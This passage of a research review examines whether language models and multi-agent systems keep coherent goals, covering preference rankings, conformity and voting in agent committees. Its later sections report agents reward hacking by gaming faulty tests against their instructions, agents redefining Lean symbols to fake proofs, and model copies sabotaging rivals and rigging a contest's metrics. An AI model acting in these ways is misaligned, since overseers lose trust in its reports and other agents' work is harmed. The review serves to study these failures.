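The method averages each answer over both orders of presentation, so a model that always picked the first option would look indifferent. Averaging produced misleading rankings in the study by Wasson and colleagues, though their strongest model, GPT-5.2, did fairly well without it. Ten of GPT-5.2's 12 sets of moral choices fitted a single ranking, and six passed even the nine-to-one test. But reversing the order changed its result for three of the six groups of dilemmas. For another model, Grok, reversing the order alone moved physical harm from the worst of seven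 violations to the second least bad in one group.

Chawla and colleagues held order and wording fixed and still found inconsistencies that no single ranking could explain. Their mixtures of rankings don't necessarily indicate competing values or goals, because mixtures also turned up on questions of fact. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the populations of American cities, two of its inferred rankings put Denver third and the main one put it 41st, though Denver is actually 19th.

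Context also changes a model's choices. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, gave five models choices similar to those in *Utility Engineering*, either alone or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking of outcomes was similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another also varied, and for the median pair the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one person's death for six of the seven world regions where that person might live. It did so for none of the regions when writing a news article or a Reddit post, or when given no context.

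This resembles a set of parts that different situations activate, as in shard theory. But it could equally come from a single goal, such as writing what suits the assignment, since an essay and a Reddit post call for different opinions. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user expects. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) draws a compatible conclusion from a wider range of studies: models have structured priorities that depend on how researchers elicit them.

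### A wrong goal or a hot mess?

A network with a single bad goal should fail in the same way each time, while one whose parts take control at random should fail differently on each attempt. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) separated these patterns by asking models the same questions at least 30 times. Error is bias when a model always gives the same wrong answer, and variance when its wrong answers are scattered. They define "error-incoherence" as the share of total error that comes from variance.

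This share rose as the models reasoned for longer, on science questions, programming tasks and safety tests alike. Because harder questions take longer, the team also compared short and long attempts at the same question. The long attempts had clearly more variance in their errors but were about as accurate. Larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as scattered as those of smaller models, though that trend was noisy.

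The team also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, meaning they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of capable AI to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

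Their measure tracks predictability, so it can't detect cycles, which can occur without any variance. Choosing randomly among conflicting parts would produce high variance, but so would pursuing a single goal with random mistakes. The tasks also had clear correct answers, and the researchers believe that training had rewarded roughly the right thing. The results are therefore weak evidence about models whose training rewarded something else, and the researchers themselves expect consistent errors to matter more in those models.

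### Does training merge the parts?

Training can remove a conflict between parts only if the conflict hurts performance during training. In the maze network's training it didn't, because the cheese was always near the corner and a tendency towards either earned the same reward. Nothing in training determined how the network should weigh one against the other, and the conflict appeared only when someone moved the cheese away from the corner.

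One part can win, as in the small transformer described in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), which had room for three different circuits that could each solve its task. Which circuit won depended on the network's random starting values. The researchers identified the winner by rebuilding the network with one circuit at a time and checking which version made the smallest errors. But because the three circuits did the same job, the result doesn't show that training would pick one winner among parts that lead to different outcomes.

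For language models, the evidence seems mixed at first. Mazeika and colleagues found fewer cycles in larger models, which suggests that preferences become more unified as models grow. But among the five models that Trhlik and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and the small Llama 3.1 8B the least. Newer models also didn't always need fewer rankings. In the study by Chawla and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for moral dilemmas but about three for jokes, while the older and smaller Gemma 3 12B needed about two for moral dilemmas and one for jokes.

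These results are compatible if more capable models are better both at staying consistent within a context and at telling contexts apart. Training to predict text would encourage both, because a model must continue a Reddit argument differently from a school essay and keep each consistent with itself. It would do little to make a network use the same trade-offs in every context.

Training on longer tasks might merge a network's competing parts. An agent that researches a question, writes to a customer and edits a database as part of one task passes through several contexts. If it undoes in one context what it achieved in another, the task fails, so training that rewards finished tasks would penalise such conflicts. It is an open question whether this would merge the parts or only teach the network to treat the whole task as one more context.

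## Do agents built from several language models keep a steady goal?

A system built from several language models is a composite agent, with the models as its possible subagents. Researchers already know these parts because someone chose the models and wrote the rules that connect them, whereas in a single neural network they have to search for competing parts. They can also read every message, swap one model for another and rerun the same task.

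Developers combine models in a few common ways. A lead model can divide a task among helpers. Several models can answer separately and vote, or they can debate, reading one another's arguments before they decide. In a chain, one model does the work and another checks it and can veto it. Many systems mix these arrangements.

### Three causes that look alike

Suppose three models choose among three plans, and the system picks one plan on Monday and another on Tuesday. The difference may be random, since language models usually choose their words partly by chance. One model may have swayed the others on Monday but not on Tuesday. Or the majority's preferences may form a cycle, so the winner depends on which two plans the system compared first. The two results alone don't show which of these happened, but changing the set-up can.

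| Change to the set-up | Random variation | Social influence | Voting cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove chance from the models' answers | disappears | remains | remains |
| Keep the models from seeing one another's answers | remains | disappears | remains |
| Offer only two options | remains | remains | disappears |

Most experiments on teams of language models make only one or two of these changes, so it is easy to blame the wrong cause.

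### Five models discuss a policy

In 2026, researchers had committees of five language models discuss 12 policy scenarios, each with three options, on subjects such as immigration, health and climate. In each of 20 rounds, every model received the scenario, a table of the members' current positions and some earlier arguments, then gave an argument and stated its preferences.

To measure instability, the researchers averaged the five members' preferences after each round and calculated how far apart these averages were in different runs. They then estimated the growth rate λ, assuming that this distance is proportional to e^(λt), where t is the round. If λ were 0.05, for example, the distance would more than double between round 3 and round 20.

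In one set of runs, the researchers removed all randomness, and exact repeats gave identical discussions. When they reworded the scenarios in 20 ways that kept the meaning, the discussions still diverged, and the committee often recommended a different policy.

Other runs used commercial models at temperature 0, which should make a model always choose its most likely next word. Identical committees still diverged. In one scenario, giving five copies of the same model different roles, such as chair or defender of rights, increased the divergence. So did mixing models from different companies without assigning roles. But the mixed committee diverged less with roles than without them. Removing the chair's role reduced divergence in all five scenarios where the researchers tried it, though the effect was clear in only two.

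Showing each model three earlier arguments instead of 15 also reduced divergence in all four scenarios tested. This suggests that social influence contributed to the divergence, because a model that reads less of the discussion has less to react to. Cycles in the majority's preferences could still have contributed, since three options are enough to form one. The researchers recorded every member's preferences, so their data could show whether any cycles occurred.

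### When the majority pulls the other way

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) studied social influence without discussion. Groups of identical models chose between two opposed opinions, such as preferring cats or dogs, or supporting more or less immigration. At each step, one randomly chosen model, with no memory of earlier steps, saw a list of what all the others supported and stated its own choice. The team tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions.

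Let m be the share of the group supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second. For almost all models and pairs, the probability that a model chose the first opinion closely followed

P = ½(1 + tanh[β(m + h)]).

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and h measures its bias towards the first opinion.

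If β is greater than 1 and h is small enough, a large group can remain stuck on the opinion that its members are biased against. With β = 2, the limit for h is about 0.27. At h = 0.2, a model chooses the first opinion 69% of the time when the others are evenly split, but if most of the group starts on the second opinion, the group settles with about 94% supporting it. At h = 0.3, a model facing an even split chooses the first opinion 77% of the time, which is enough of a bias to bring the group back to the first opinion.

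For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the pairs fell in the range where a group can get stuck, compared with about 30% for a small version of ChatGPT. The researchers then added models that always supported one side. On one question about gender, 35 of these models changed the opinion of a group of 50, and the group kept its new opinion after they left. On renewable energy, even 225 of them had no lasting effect.

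Two groups with identical members can therefore hold opposite opinions because their histories differ. An observer would infer that the groups have different, stable goals. Voting cycles were impossible because there were only two options. De Marzo and colleagues call a group "misaligned" when it departs from its own usual choice, which may or may not match human values. The models saw only a count of opinions, with no task to complete or arguments to weigh, so conformity may be weaker in a team with real work to do.

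### Does a larger group settle down?

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) examines groups of models that start with no opinions. In each round of its game, two randomly chosen models each pick one of two words. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each model remembers its last five encounters. To simulate very large groups, the team measured how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible set of memories.

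Playing the game could strengthen or reverse a bias that single models already had, or create one where they had none. For example, a single Llama model preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to agree on "gay". Single models from four developers had nearly the same tendencies when choosing between "her" and "his", but in groups, two of the models settled on "her" and the other two on "his".

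Larger groups were more predictable. Above a certain size, groups that reached agreement always agreed on the same word. That size ranged from two models to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Flint and colleagues started every group with empty memories, so their result is compatible with that of De Marzo and colleagues, whose groups formed opinions that depended on their history. Even when a group is large enough to remove the effect of chance, its choice may still depend on where it starts. A developer who has tested one model, or a team of five, may still be wrong about how a team of 500 will behave.

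### Answers that make sense only separately

A system can also contradict itself when its models neither vote nor influence one another. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example in which four models each estimate the probability that the largest American AI start-up to go public in 2026 will come from a particular sector. Each model is given a different sector, and the four sectors cover all the possibilities, but the probabilities add up to 2.5. If the system bet on these probabilities, an outsider could sell it four tickets, one for each sector, for a total of $2.50. Exactly one ticket would pay $1, so the outsider would be certain to make $1.50.

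In the main experiment, four models each answered the same set of related questions, and Kotawala adjusted each model's answers to make them consistent. The system then took each answer from a randomly chosen model. The share of the 1,876 resulting combinations that broke the laws of probability depended on how the questions were related.

| Relation between the questions | Inconsistent combinations |
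|---|---|
| Exactly one of several outcomes will happen | 94% |
| One statement is the opposite of the other | 66% |
| One statement means "A or B" | 43% |
| One statement means "A and B" | 33% |

These figures count every violation, however small. With stronger models, 97.8% of the combinations in the first row were inconsistent, but the average size of the inconsistency fell by 39%. When separate runs of one model gave all the answers, 22% to 60% of the inconsistency remained. Inconsistency also remained at temperature 0. The main cause is therefore the division of labour, rather than chance or influence. Only one model answers each question, much as each committee in a legislature handles its own subject.

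A simple remedy is to have every model answer every question and then average the answers. The average is consistent if each model's own answers are, but with four models this takes four times as many answers. A method that needs fewer answers is to adjust the probabilities to the nearest consistent set, though someone must tell the system how the questions are related. In the start-up example, this means subtracting 0.375 from each probability, provided that none falls below zero. Prompting the models with such information instead helped less. When Kotawala showed them the other outcomes, the other models' answers and the rule that the probabilities must add up to one, inconsistency fell in 16 of 20 cases but never disappeared.

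### How cheating spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents that share their work keep to an assigned rule. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was wrong and always failed correct code. Agents had instructions not to get around the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. They could still cheat, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected. The 17 experiments involved about 20,000 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna.

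When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Agents didn't always need to be in a team to cheat. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents who worked alone but read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 team members who didn't read it. The sentence describes how the system judges work, so a small change in the rules altered the agents' behaviour before any of them could influence another.

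A teammate's cheat can lead an agent to cheat by suggesting that cheating is allowed or by showing how to do it, and there is evidence for both. Showing lone agents a working cheat without saying where it came from raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. When all agents saw the same cheat, a note that an audit had reversed its acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so most still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated.

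Warnings worked better if they came early. After an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record hadn't yet labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if the record already labelled it as accepted.

The agents' behavior changed only for as long as they could remember what they had seen, and the models themselves did not change. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were more likely than other agents to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% versus 32%). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

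Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. On one problem, when honest agents gave no warnings, cheating spread from a single planted cheater to 30% of the other agents within a few rounds. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. The spread of cheating is therefore a real risk, but it depends on the problem and the model.

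Cheating has also spread without a planted cheater. Import AI (2026) describes 100 agents that Google DeepMind set to work on 71 open mathematical problems. The agents wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and every accepted proof went into a shared library. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found that it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols. The trick spread through the library, and less than 90 minutes after the start, the agents had "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Some agents objected, but nobody was actively monitoring the complaints channel.

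### Teams that stayed on task

Other teams have pursued an assigned aim for days. In August 2026, dozens of agents running a model from Anthropic spent 11 days writing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The proof had 13 million lines and used 29,500 intermediate theorems. The first attempts had failed, and Anthropic reports that the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform with a shared map of the statements still to prove and how each depended on the others. A researcher also gave occasional instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon.

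*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run in which one lead agent and 999 helpers proved the theorem in 28.7 hours without the special platform or a researcher steering them. They still had a lot of outside help. The experimenters gave them 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, and 47 results from the earlier proof. A grader checked every submission, and the lead received 19 automatic messages that gave the time left and encouraged it to continue.

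A lead agent isn't always necessary either. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes having 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions for a computer. They worked through nearly 2,000 sessions without active human intervention, and their compiler can build the Linux operating system. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Sent 16 Claudes to Build a C Compiler* (2026), no agent directed the others, and each chose its own work.

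By contrast, leadership did little for teams that had no clear test to pass. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of agents spent 12 hours making a fantasy game. The games were all bad, whether the agents were only told to form teams, had assigned roles, or had a chief executive who gave out the work.

| Project | Central direction | Outside test | Result |
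|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, first run | a researcher, occasionally | Lean | proof |
| Fermat, second run | a lead agent | Lean and a grader | proof |
| Compiler | none | whether it builds Linux | working compiler |
| Fantasy game | none, assigned roles or a chief executive | none | poor games |

This suggests that an outside test did more than central direction to keep the teams steady. But the projects differed in their models, size and difficulty. A controlled experiment would give the same team the same task with and without a lead, and with and without an outside test.

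The test also has to be hard to fool. DeepMind's agents wrote their proofs in Lean too, but their grader failed to detect that some symbols had changed meaning. For the first proof of Fermat's theorem, a separate program confirmed that the statement the agents had proved matched the standard one, which should catch that trick. Shared records helped agents on each team build on one another's work, but they also spread cheating when false proofs could enter them.

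### What happens when the aims conflict?

All the members of these teams had the same assignment. In another Anthropic experiment, three copies of a model each had to translate the same program into a different programming language, without knowing about the other copies. The copies soon began sabotaging one another, locking accounts and running programs that repeatedly shut down a rival's work.

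The conflict ended in a truce in 98% of 120 runs with Mythos 5, but with two older models, most runs ended by force or never settled. So different instructions alone can give identical models opposed goals, and the system's revealed goal may be that of the most forceful copy.

Some copies of Mythos 5 agreed to settle the matter with a contest to see whose version performed best. The agent that wanted the language Rust looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the other agents accepted the result and gave up their own assignments. This is close to Riker's prediction that parts with opposed goals will fight over the rules. The contest also gave the program a single stable goal, which only one of the three agents had started with.

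### Changing the voting rule

Researchers have begun to compare voting rules in teams of models. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) tested seven. Three require agreement from more than half of the models, more than two-thirds, or all of them. In the other four, the models vote for one answer, rank the answers, approve as many as they like, or divide 25 points among them. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) found that a simple vote for one answer settled questions fastest. Approval voting settled them without a further round in only about 27% of cases, because ties are more common when each model can approve several answers. These experiments measure speed and accuracy on questions that have correct answers, so they can't show whether a committee's preferences form cycles.

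*SoK* (2026), a review of economic systems for AI agents, compared majority rule with unanimity. The researchers formed every possible committee of one, two, three, five or seven members from eight models, and gave each committee the same 120 requests to approve or reject. By one count, single models approved between 19 and 67 requests, while committees of seven deciding by majority approved between 42 and 50. This narrower range isn't strong evidence that larger committees are steadier. Eight models can form only eight committees of seven, and any two of those committees share six members, so they were bound to behave alike.

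A better voting rule doesn't help if the votes are based on poor information. When most members of a group prefer the worse of two options, for example, a ranked vote gives the same result as a simple majority. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew something the others didn't, and they could discuss the choice before voting. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

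Varying the agenda would test for voting cycles more directly. Researchers could ask several models to rank three options privately, with randomness removed, and look for groups whose majority preferences form a cycle. They could then use the same rankings to compare the options in every order and see whether the last one introduced always wins. Copies of one model might rarely produce such a cycle because they tend to make similar choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of the code.

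The researchers could next let the models discuss the options before ranking them again. Conformity might make the rankings similar enough to remove the cycle. The group's choices would then be coherent, but its top choice could depend on which model spoke first. Whoever set the speaking order could then influence the result, as whoever set the voting order could before.
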